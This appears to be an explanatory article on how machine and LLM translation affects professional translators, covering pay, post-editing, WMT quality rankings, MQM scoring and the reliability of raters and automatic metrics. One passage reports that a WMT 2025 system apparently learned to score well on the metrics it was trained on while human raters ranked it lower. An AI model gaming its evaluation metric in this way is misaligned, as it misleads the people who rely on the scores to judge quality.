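# How AI translation affects professional translators: quality judgements, purchasing, pay and status

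## How translation is bought, paid for and checked

Professional translators work with written text, and most are freelancers. Machine translation (MT) comes from dedicated systems such as Google Translate and DeepL, and increasingly from large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is now good enough that many buyers order less human translation, or pay translators to correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own. The effect on translators depends a good deal on how the trade works, particularly on who in the trade can tell a good translation from a bad one.

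### One manual, from client to reviser

A typical translation job might begin when a British distributor of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, needs the 10,000-word manual for a new German model translated into English. The purchasing manager, who reads no German, sends the file to a language service provider (LSP), an agency that sells translation and usually hires freelancers to do it. A project manager there agrees a price and deadline, finds a translator and a second linguist to check the work, then returns the finished file. Language companies outsource about 60% of their business this way, according to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025). The survey's figures are rough because they come from the estimates and opinions of 1,322 respondents, mainly freelancers and small firms in Europe.

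The main international standard for such work is ISO's *Translation services* (2015), known as ISO 17100. It requires translators to understand the source language and be fluent in the target language. They must also have a translation degree, another degree plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of experience. The reviser, who compares the English with the German, must meet the same requirements and also have experience in the subject. ATC, the British trade association for language companies, calls this check the "compulsory second pair of eyes". ISO sets no language requirement for project managers, who may well be managing the same manual's translation into a dozen languages and reading none of them. The standard also provides for a reviewer, a specialist in the field (here perhaps a nurse) who reads only the English and judges whether it suits its purpose.

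So only the translator and the reviser can compare the German with the English, while everyone else sees just one of the two texts. If the German manufacturer had ordered the manual in Vietnamese, its staff would have been worse off than the British distributor, because they would know exactly what the text should say but be unable to read it.

Clients cannot reliably tell from the name of a check what it includes. ISO uses "revision" for comparing the translation with the source text and "review" for reading the translation alone. But in *Translation tasks*, one agency's description of its services, a third-party "review" includes consulting the source text, and the reviewer writes a separate report without changing the translation.

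### Accuracy and fluency

A translation is accurate if it says what the source says, and fluent if it reads well. Suppose the German manual gives a delivery rate of 5 µg per minute. Here are two English versions:

- The pump delivers 5 micrograms per minute.
- The pump delivers 5 milligrams per minute.

The second sentence is good English, but the dose is a thousand times too high. A nurse who knows the drug might notice the error. Otherwise, the only way to catch it is to compare the sentence with the German, which the purchasing manager cannot do.

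The medical translator Carol Bereuter came across an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter for "micro" into "milli". She said such errors have become much harder to spot because the text around them now sounds natural. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reported her account, drawing on a BBC interview.

Some fluent mistranslations are obvious even to readers who don't know the source language, but those readers may still need someone who does to tell them the correct meaning. In September 2026 Facebook showed English readers a translated Welsh news story in which two farmers had "completed an ethnic harvesting challenge over the weekend". A Welsh reader explained that the story was about a 24-hour sheep-shearing marathon for charity. Holderness (2026), in *Trust tech translation?*, passed this explanation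 on to fellow freelance journalists and asked for another Welsh speaker to confirm it.

### Paying by the word

Freelance translators usually charge by the word, counted in the source text. Rates differ widely by language, subject and client. In a translators' forum thread, *Rate proposal for an international institution*, a legal professional in France who translated on the side mentioned charging 0.09 to 0.15 a word, presumably in euros. These are one person's rates, not an average. At €0.12 a word, for example, the translator of the pump manual earns €1,200. The agency charges the distributor more than that because it must also pay the reviser and the project manager.

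Per-word pay depends on the length of the text, so a translator who spends an hour finding the correct term for a valve earns the same as one who guesses. The purchasing manager will probably never know whether the translator researched the term or guessed.

Translators also don't earn the full rate for every word. They work in computer-aided translation (CAT) tools, which store each translated sentence with its source in a database called a translation memory. When a new text comes in, the tool checks each sentence against the database for an exact match or a near ("fuzzy") one. Manuals for successive models share much of their text. If 4,000 words of the new manual match the old one exactly, 2,000 match nearly and 4,000 are new, an agency that pays nothing for exact matches and half the rate for near ones will pay for 5,000 words. The fee then drops from €1,200 to €600.

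Those proportions are invented, but the mechanism is common in agency contracts. A clause in the contract database Law Insider lets the agency apply the client's discount to the translator's and reviser's pay. Exact matches earn nothing if the agency has prepared the file properly. Translators have long disliked this. One argues in another forum thread, *Quoting rates for 100% matches, reps and fuzzies for a contractor*, that even an exact match takes time because somebody has to read it, understand it and fit it to the surrounding sentences.

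A perfect match from a translation memory can still be the wrong translation. The German sentence "Nehmen Sie sie vor der Reinigung ab" means "Remove it before cleaning" if the text has just mentioned one cover, and "Remove them before cleaning" if it has just mentioned two clamps. The memory will offer the translation stored last year as a perfect match in both cases.

A translation memory also remains after the job is finished. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, note that many researchers think translators should have some rights in these databases, but that the question remains legally untested. In practice, large organisations accumulate the data through contract or precedent, and it may be used to train MT systems and LLMs. Some translators have therefore supplied training data, without further pay, for software that now competes with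 them.

### Post-editing

Post-editing means correcting machine output instead of translating from scratch. ISO defines it narrowly, excluding cases where a translator accepts or rejects a machine suggestion inside a computer-assisted translation tool. In practice, much depends on who chose to use machine translation. Freelancers told ELIS Research that 24% of their projects arrived already machine-translated, mostly from language companies, but 69% of them also used machine translation on their own initiative. Overall, language companies reported using it in 50% of their projects and freelancers in 54%.

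Buyers can order full post-editing, which should bring the text up to the level of a human translation, or light post-editing, which fixes only what is wrong or unintelligible. In Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*, the post-editing trainer Enrico Antonio Mion said he managed 700 words an hour for full post-editing and 1,000 for light. At those speeds, the pump manual would take about fourteen hours for full post-editing or ten for light. Clients generally expect a lower rate per word for post-editing. Some managers of language companies would rather drop per-word rates altogether. In a discussion published in 2025 by ELIA, a European trade association, one called for payment based on expertise instead.

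Post-editing also unsettles the system of checks. ISO 17100 does not cover it, and it has a separate standard, ISO 18587, from 2017. ISO 17100 is now due to be updated, and ATC expects an argument over whether post-editing should count as revision or as a first translation that still needs to be revised. If the post-editor counts as the reviser, only one person who reads German will work on the pump manual before it reaches the hospital ward, instead of two as before.

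Some buyers now require only machine translation and treat human work as an optional extra. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which had never used commercial translation services before, put out a tender for them. They set automatic translation as the minimum requirement and listed human correction among the options that bidders could offer and price.

### Direct clients, staff posts and books

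Freelancers in the ELIS Research survey got 42% of their work from direct clients, with no agency in between. They found direct clients much easier to bargain with, and a majority said it was virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms with large language companies. Translators' tools also differ with how they work. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in January and February of that year and sorted them into rough types. Seven worked more directly with clients and preferred dictionaries, pen and paper, and their own knowledge of a field. Eight typically worked in teams or for agencies and companies, often strictly within the software set up for them. The other four worked for themselves and chose whatever tools they liked. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and social media, so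 the counts are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

Staff translators earn a salary that does not depend on how many words they translate in a month. The institutions of the European Union are well-known employers of staff translators and were still hiring in the autumn of 2026. The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) describes their search for English translators, aimed mainly at Ireland. The institutions also buy translation from outside contractors. The European Parliament (2026) gives a page count with each assignment it sends them. Unlike the pump distributor, such a buyer has its own staff who can read both texts.

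Book translators usually work for a publisher, under a contract for one title. The translation is a derivative work, subject to the original author's rights under the Berne Convention on copyright, and ISO notes that the author and translator can agree on who owns what in it. The publisher's editor may not know the original language, and is then in much the same position as the purchasing manager. Cheap machine translation is on offer here too. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who mentions a British company that will put a work of fiction through AI for $100, less than the translator of the pump manual would earn for 1,000 words.

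### From statistical systems to language models

In 1966 a report for the US government, known as ALPAC, found machine translation inadequate, both raw and post-edited, and American funding collapsed. Chechelnitsky and colleagues recount that the report still saw promise in computer aids for human translators, including forerunners of the translation memory.

Google launched Translate in 2006 as a statistical system, a kind that learns from large collections of text how often words and short phrases occur and which phrases translate which, then pieces together a likely translation. An Android app followed in 2010. By April 2016 the service had grown from two languages to 103 and from hundreds of users to hundreds of millions, according to Google (2016). Its mistakes in those years could be obvious. Livingstone, who used to check translations for a living, remembers a client's document in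 which Google Translate had turned the asthma programme of HIP, a health insurance plan, into Spanish for "asthma of the hip".

Later in 2016 Google moved to neural networks. A neural system takes in the whole sentence, then produces the translation word by word, basing each word on the source and the words already written. The output became far more fluent. LLMs reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022. They learn mainly from ordinary text, need much less translated text for a given pair of languages, and can follow instructions about tone or terminology. ChatGPT correctly translated the phrase about HIP when Livingstone entered it.

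Google's services translate around a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, in almost 250 languages, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). The phrase people translated most often was "thank you", which hardly anyone would have hired a professional to translate, so the total should not be read as work taken from translators. Direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, came to an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to a BBC figure cited by Colliander. ATC (2026) finds that almost all language companies now use AI, though some use it much more than others.

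### Good enough, or a loss nobody sees

Suppose the distributor decides next year to use an LLM instead of a human translator for two documents, an internal list of spare parts and the manual for the next pump. Both decisions would look the same in the accounts.

Moorkens and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that one of them, Andy Way, proposed in 2013, that the degree of automation should fit the value, risk and shelf-life of the text. Few people will reread a social media post after a couple of hours, so a mistake in it does little harm. Instructions to hospital patients need a good deal of human oversight. By that rule it is sensible to automate the parts list, because warehouse staff will discover a wrong entry when they open the box. Machine translation serves the buyer about as well as the translator did, for less money, and the buyer can confirm this.

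The distributor reads the English manual, finds it clear and sees no difference from what the agency used to deliver. If "milligrams" on page 40 is a mistranslation, nobody at the company can tell. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning the seller can know more about the quality of a service than the buyer does.

One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the buyer would still drop the translator after a bilingual reader had pointed out the errors. The answer is probably yes for the parts list and no for the manual. Even so, the distributor may not have lost anything by using an LLM for the manual, although it could not check the translation. If the translation has no serious mistakes, the distributor has saved money safely.

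## How good machine translation is when professionals judge it

Whether the pump distributor lost anything by using an LLM for its manual depends on how often LLM translations contain serious mistakes, compared with a human translator's. For years researchers have paid people who read both languages to count such mistakes, mainly to compare one machine with another. They often include a human translation, so their results also show how machines compare with people.

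### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The most thorough method in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A trained annotator, ideally a professional translator, compares the translation with the source and marks every stretch of text that contains an error. The annotator assigns each error a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a narrower type within it, such as mistranslation or grammar, then rates it as minor or major. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5. The points are totalled for each segment, typically a sentence or a paragraph, and a lower score is better.

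Suppose this passage comes from the machine's version of the pump manual:

> Check the tube on air bubbles before each use. The pump delivers 5 milligrams per minute. If the alarm sounds, close the clamp and call a nurse.

The German gives the rate in micrograms, and the rest of the English manual calls the tube a "line". An annotator might mark three errors:

| Words marked | Error | Severity | Points |
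|---|---|---|---|
| "on air bubbles" | Fluency: grammar (should be "for") | Minor | 1 |
| "tube" | Terminology: "line" everywhere else | Minor | 1 |
| "milligrams" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The purchasing manager, who reads only the English, could find both minor errors but not the major one, and would score the passage 2 instead of 7.

MQM's error weights are crude, so a thousandfold error in a dose counts as much as five wrong prepositions. Its core version has 36 narrow error types and the full version about 200, and some of them overlap. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that this forces annotators to make arbitrary choices.

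### Error Span Annotation

A lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the error categories. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the whole segment from 0 (none of the meaning is preserved) to 100 (the translation is perfect). Rankings use this score and ignore the number of errors. Marking errors still influences the score, because an annotator who has just marked a major error is unlikely to give the segment a high score.

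### Human translations in the WMT rankings

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, uses both methods. Its organisers collect recent texts and gather machine translations of them from research groups, companies and public services. They have also traditionally paid agencies for a human translation, known as the reference because software can compare the machines' output with it. Human raters score the reference as well as the machine translations.

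*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, the two human translations from English into German ranked sixth and ninth out of 19, the one from English into Spanish ranked eighth out of 15, and the one from Japanese into Chinese ranked second out of 15.

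In 2024, the best machine translation narrowly beat the best human translation, by 0.13 points per segment from Japanese into Chinese, 0.27 from English into German and 0.43 from English into Spanish. The smallest gap equals about one minor error in every eight segments, and the largest about two in every five.

Human translations also vary considerably in quality. In 2022 WMT had two human translations of the same English texts into German. One ranked first and the other third, with a machine translation second. The lowest-ranked human reference of the earlier years, from Chinese into English in 2023, came 12th out of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. They marked many errors in the machine translations too, so strict marking doesn't explain the low rank, and WMT had probably bought a poor translation.

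How machine translation compares with human translation also depends on the translator's experience. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators, but more than mid-level and senior ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it still illustrates how widely skill varies among human translators.

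Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared human and machine translations in 15 language pairs:

| Language pair | Rank of human translation | Human score | Best machine score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
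| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 | Paid crowd |
| English–Korean | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | Paid crowd |
| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 | Paid crowd |
| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 | University group |
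| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 | University group |
| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 | Paid crowd |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 | Paid crowd |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 | Paid crowd |
| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 | University group |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |

The negative scores are MQM points, where closer to zero is better, and the rest are ESA scores out of 100. A range of ranks means the ratings don't clearly separate the human translation from those ranked near it. The human translation was in the top group in six language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest machine translation system overall.

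The choice of raters, listed in the last column, may matter as much as the ranks. Professional translators, along with some linguists, rated six of the language pairs and put the human translation in the top group in five. The paid crowd and the university group together rated the other nine and put it there in one. The crowd consisted of bilingual native speakers who had performed well on the platform of Toloka, a data-labelling company, and the university group included linguists, researchers and students. The table therefore does not show that professionals generally prefer machine translation, although they did rank the human translation below ten machines from English into Chinese. The difference between the groups of raters is only a pattern in 15 results, and the pairs also differed in language and in who supplied the human translation. Machines are also weaker in Icelandic and Estonian,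 whoever rates them.

Some of the ratings look hasty. English–Ukrainian raters spent an average of 23 seconds on each segment, or about 0.3 seconds per source word, which is roughly enough time to read either the source or the translation, but not both. For Czech–German, where the human translation did badly, Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator.

A recheck of the English–Serbian results confirmed the machine's lead. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation reviewed nine of the translations on 40 documents and found that the official raters had missed some obviously wrong words and marked some correct passages as errors. The raters may have underrated the human translation, but it was still clearly worse than Gemini's. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These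 made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's and 1% or less in several others.

### Accuracy and fluency under slower reading

Popov and colleagues had 13 professional linguists re-rate the human reference and the seven best machine translations of 497 segments from WMT's 2024 English–Russian round. The linguists gave separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. They spent a median of more than six minutes on each translated segment, compared with about half a minute in the original rating, and marked seven times as many errors.

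Two of the seven machine translation systems scored higher than the human translation on accuracy. Dubformer, from an AI dubbing company, scored 83.7 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 82.4, compared with 80.8 for the human translation. The other five systems were less accurate than the human translation. The human translation was more fluent than all seven, scoring 87.1 compared with 84.1 for Dubformer and 78.8 for Claude. When Popov and colleagues added up the severity of all the errors, the human translation, Dubformer and Claude were too close to rank.

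In this test the best machines kept closer to the meaning than the human translator, who wrote better Russian. The pump manual might suggest the reverse, but a fluent sentence that hides a wrong dose doesn't show that machines are generally more fluent and less accurate than translators. A buyer who reads only the translation might notice the machine's weaker Russian without seeing that it is more accurate.

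The comparison covers only one language pair, with systems from 2024. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system was included but ranked only sixth of the eight translations on accuracy and third on fluency.

### What the rankings leave out

WMT's human references are ordinary paid commissions. In 2025 a different partner sponsored each language pair, and several agencies did the work. Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations don't necessarily get the level of checking that a sworn translation or a published book would. Where Gemini beat the human reference, it therefore beat a routine order, which is probably the standard most buyers pay for. This doesn't show that it would beat a more thoroughly checked translation, such as a hospital manual that a second linguist has revised against the German.

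The comparison also favours machines, because WMT usually rates about 18 systems against one human translation in each language pair, and attention then goes to the best system. If WMT had commissioned 18 human translations and reported the best one, the human result would look better. This selection effect mattered more in 2024, when a different system won each of the three language pairs, than in 2025, when Gemini won most of them.

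The texts are short and general. For 2025, WMT chose news, social media posts, speech, fiction, dialogue and school exercises, partly so that raters would need no specialist knowledge. The segments averaged roughly 100 words, and each speech document was a clip of 30 to 50 seconds. In the two language pairs that used MQM, annotators saw at most 12 source sentences of a document. They won't notice inconsistent terms in a long document, such as a manual that uses "line" on page 4 and "tube" on page 40. Marking errors also gives little credit for an author's voice, which matters most in literary translation.

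Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the pump manual has 100 segments. A translator makes one minor mistake in every second segment and gets 50 penalty points, an average of 0.5 per segment. The machine's only mistake is getting the dose wrong, which gives it 5 points, an average of 0.05. By this measure the machine is ten times better, even though only its version could harm a patient. Real results are less extreme, but no system was reliably excellent in 2025. For most segments, at least one machine scored 90 or more out of 100, but even the top machine in each language pair often scored lower than that.

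Six groups contributed extra tests that year, each aimed at particular difficulties. Together, the tests showed that the best systems still had trouble with technical terminology, non-standard writing and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

The choice of system matters a great deal in smaller languages. From English into Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 out of 100, GPT-4.1 68.0 and Claude 4 47.8. From English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, neither the machines nor the human translation reached 10, but the raters agreed so little that the ratings may be unreliable.

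The 2025 ranks are more likely to understate than overstate what a buyer can get today. WMT deliberately picked harder texts that year. For speech, it gave the machines an automatic transcript that contained errors, though they could also use the audio, and raters judged the translations against the video. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

Specialised documents need to be tested separately. In a 2026 study of US government legal texts with 27 professional translators, post-editing was faster than translating from scratch and produced similar quality. This is good evidence for using machine translation in demanding work when a professional corrects it. The study doesn't show that raw output is fit to publish, because professionals had read the source and corrected the drafts before the quality was judged.

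### Automatic metrics

Professional rating is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, programs that score translations. The oldest kind compares a translation with a human reference. chrF, for example, counts the short sequences of letters the two share. "The pump delivers 5 milligrams per minute" shares nearly all its letters with the correct sentence, so it would score very well.

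Newer metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict the score a person would give. They can give a good translation a high score even when its wording differs from the reference. Some metrics compare the translation directly with the source, so they can be used when no human reference translation exists. Developers can also ask an LLM to judge the translation.

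Automatic metrics can badly misjudge translation quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in WMT's 2025 automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it lower in most of them. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this was because its developers had trained it using two similar metrics, so it had learned to produce translations that score well on metrics. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first automatically, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which a metric can easily miss if the target language isn't specified.

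Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, found the same weakness in metrics that need no reference translation. They generated up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents and used such metrics to select the best. A language detector then flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, about nine of them by mistake. Of the 198 that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Adding a penalty for the wrong language solved the problem.

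Even without such blunders, the metrics were poor at judging individual passages. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them on WMT's 2025 ratings. When two translations were compared, the metrics' scores matched the human raters' choice of the better one 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues scored each machine translation twice, once against a good human reference and once against a version of that reference with a deliberate error, such as "Pablo Picasso's painting" where the source names the painter as Vicente Siso. A sound metric should not give a translation a higher score because the reference is wrong.

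The metrics were least reliable when names in the reference were swapped. The two best, xCOMET and MetricX, scored translations higher against the reference with the wrong name than against the correct one in 27% and 23% of segments. These rates rose to 38% and 30% when the test changed the fewest names, which is closest to how such errors occur in real references. On average, both metrics still scored translations higher against the correct reference, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is too strong for these two.

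chrF, an older program that only counts shared letters, went wrong in 98% of segments, and its scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. This is strange, because putting a wrong name in the reference should normally reduce the overlap. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the altered references, and the model may have changed more than the names.

The experiment shows that a faulty reference can mislead a metric, but it does not measure how often a metric would miss a wrong name in the translation itself, which a buyer would want to know.

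### Machine translations as the reference

If human references contain errors and are often judged worse than machine output, there is less reason to pay for them. For its 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage the translators preparing references to post-edit machine output, and that many language pairs would have no human reference at all. In its instructions for a companion task on automatic metrics, WMT (2026) said that any references would be machine output that people had post-edited or software had selected. In the end, people did translate some texts from scratch, but WMT, which used to commission such translations routinely, now orders fewer of them, as some other buyers do.

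Machine-made reference translations seem to work as a substitute for human ones when ranking translation systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to compare the output of 30 systems with machine-made references, then with human translations of the same 1,363 segments. Agreement with the human raters' ranking was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

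They also found that chrF scores based on machine-made references were biased towards GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of those references. GPT-5.5 ranked first on these scores but eighth when people rated the translations.

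## What inexperienced evaluators miss

In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They had paid bilingual crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to score translated sentences from 0 to 100 for how well each conveyed the Chinese. The average scores for the machine and human translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which the researchers defined as parity.

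By that definition, unreliable raters give machine translation an advantage. Raters who score carelessly, or can't tell a good translation from a passable one, add noise to the scores, which makes it harder to show that the human translation is better.

Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could repeat the test with different raters and texts. Their results show how much ratings of translation quality depend on who is judging and how much of the text they see. The systems tested were much weaker than today's, so the results don't show how good machine translation is now.

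### Translators and other bilinguals

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank three English translations of the same news articles, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. After converting the rankings into scores, they found that the professionals gave the human translation a clear lead of 1.05 points over Microsoft's. The researchers also put the human translation first, but its lead over Microsoft's was 0.38 points, which could be due to chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, at 0.25 compared with 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

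There were only five evaluators, and they differed in native language as well as training. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Some of the gap may therefore come from knowledge of English rather than skill in translation.

Microsoft's choice of texts had also favoured the machine. About half of the Chinese sentences to be translated into English had themselves been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Toral and colleagues found no clear difference between Microsoft's system and the human translator on these sentences, but found the human translation clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese.

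Sheila Castilho and colleagues had already found in a 2017 study of 11 languages that crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did, for both fluency and accuracy, in every language pair. The crowd workers also changed very little when they could correct the text. Castilho and colleagues suggested that people without translation training don't notice subtle differences and accept an awkward sentence when they can't see how to improve it.

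WMT produced more claims of parity in 2019. Its raters, crowd workers and machine translation researchers, judged that machines matched human translators from German into English and from English into Russian, and beat them from English into German. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested all three results with eight translators and six non-translators. This time the non-translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language.

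| Language pair | Raters | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 translators | 37% | 35% |
| English–German | 3 non-translators | 37% | 42% |
| English–Russian | 4 translators | 42% | 34% |
| English–Russian | 2 non-translators | 46% | 36% |
| German–English | Translator 1 | 46% | 34% |
| German–English | Translator 2 | 57% | 35% |
| German–English | 1 non-translator | 19% | 66% |

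The remaining judgements were ties. The two groups differed greatly on translations from German into English, but that result depends on a single non-translator. On translations from English into Russian, the non-translators favoured the human version about as strongly as the translators did. So inexperienced raters seem more lenient towards machine translation on average, but not in every case.

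Parity held from English into German, where neither group had a clear preference. From German into English, the result depended on which of two human translations the machine was compared with. The table shows the one the translators preferred. The machine equalled the other, which WMT had used as its standard for scoring and which the non-translator thought was the better human translation.

Most people who use machine translation aren't translators, as Toral points out, so perhaps parity should mean that ordinary users see no difference. That standard is reasonable for a text that only has to please its readers, but not for the pump manual, because a nurse who doesn't notice a mistranslated dose may give it to a patient.

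### Single sentences and whole articles

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) used only professional translators with at least three years' experience as evaluators. The translators chose between Microsoft's translation and a human one, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. Four could see the Chinese original and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the two translations and judged which was better English.

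| Question | Text shown | Human | Machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Article | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Which is better English? | Article | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The professionals leaned towards the machine translation when they judged accuracy one sentence at a time, though the difference could be due to chance. They clearly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. Hiring professionals alone would not have corrected Microsoft's result if they had still judged accuracy from isolated sentences.

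One article was about a new app for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences might find the name odd, but can't know that it changes.

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. LLMs can process a whole article at once and probably make this mistake less often, but raters still need to read the whole article to notice it.

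In 2019 WMT began showing raters the sentences in order and stopped using source texts that were themselves translations. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that an English–Czech system, which had beaten the human translation in 2018, scored significantly below it in 2019.

### Fluency mistaken for accuracy

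In the 2018 experiment, the translators who saw only the English preferred the human version more strongly than those who could compare it with the Chinese. Microsoft's machine translation was still clumsy enough to put them off. Evaluators who read a translation without its source therefore favour whichever version reads better, which isn't always the machine's.

Human translations can benefit from this too. In 2020 Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation of the Chinese articles from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English more natural. One of the researchers checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The edited translation left out some of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in Microsoft's. For example, it dropped the word "recently" from a sentence about meetings between Apple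 and the Chinese retailer Suning.

Professional translators then compared the two human translations, article by article. Those who could see the Chinese judged the first one more accurate in 64% of comparisons and the edited one in 27%. Those who saw only the English slightly favoured the edited one, by 44% to 34%, though the difference could be chance. A client who couldn't read Chinese would have had no reason to reject the translation with more missing.

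In a 2018 pilot survey, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat showed ordinary users a mix of good translations, accurate but clumsy ones, and fluent but wrong ones. The users reacted strongly to the clumsy translations and were much less concerned about the wrong ones.

Readers who don't know the source language can miss errors in LLM translations too. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) evaluates three commercial models on Galen, a Roman-era physician who wrote in Greek. Specialists found that fluent passages could contain serious errors in technical terms, which a reader without Greek could not detect. The models could also produce confident nonsense where the surviving Greek text was corrupt, whereas a human translator would normally tell the reader about the corruption.

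### One overall score

In most of WMT's evaluations at the time, raters gave each translation a single number. They had to decide for themselves how much a small inaccuracy mattered compared with an awkward phrase, and they didn't have to mark either. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with MQM, in which annotators mark every error, using the same translations from WMT's 2020 round for both.

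There were ten English-to-German translations, three of them human. Linguists produced one of the human translations by rewording an existing translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The table shows where each ranked among the ten.

| Raters and method | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human, reworded | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's researchers and translators, score from 0 to 100 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
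| Crowd workers, score from 0 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Professional translators, score from 0 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Professional translators, MQM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The reworded translation came last in WMT's ranking, but the professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that inexperienced raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A rater can check a literal translation against the source phrase by phrase, but to judge one that recasts the sentence, the rater must understand both versions and decide whether they mean the same thing.

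The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison, because both groups used the same scale and could see the whole document. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the ten translations, with average scores from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The two sets of ratings cost about the same.

Professionals produced almost the same ranking whether they gave one score or marked every error, so in this study the choice of rater mattered more than the method. Marking every error cost three times as much but made the professionals more consistent with each other. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, their agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.58 for English–German and from 0.17 to 0.41 for Chinese–English.

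WMT's crowd workers scored Chinese–English translations by how well each matched another English translation, without seeing the Chinese source. The only human translation they rated came last of nine, but professionals who could read the source ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

WMT later changed its procedures to favour professional translators over crowd workers, as *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) describes. It still uses some crowd workers.

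### Time and effort

Some of what evaluators seem to miss through inexperience may be due to haste. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists re-rate WMT's 2024 English–Russian translations. They also gave the job to native Russian speakers with advanced English, who didn't need a translation degree or any experience as translators. These assessors used the same rating method as WMT's original raters.

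| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Assessors without translation training | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

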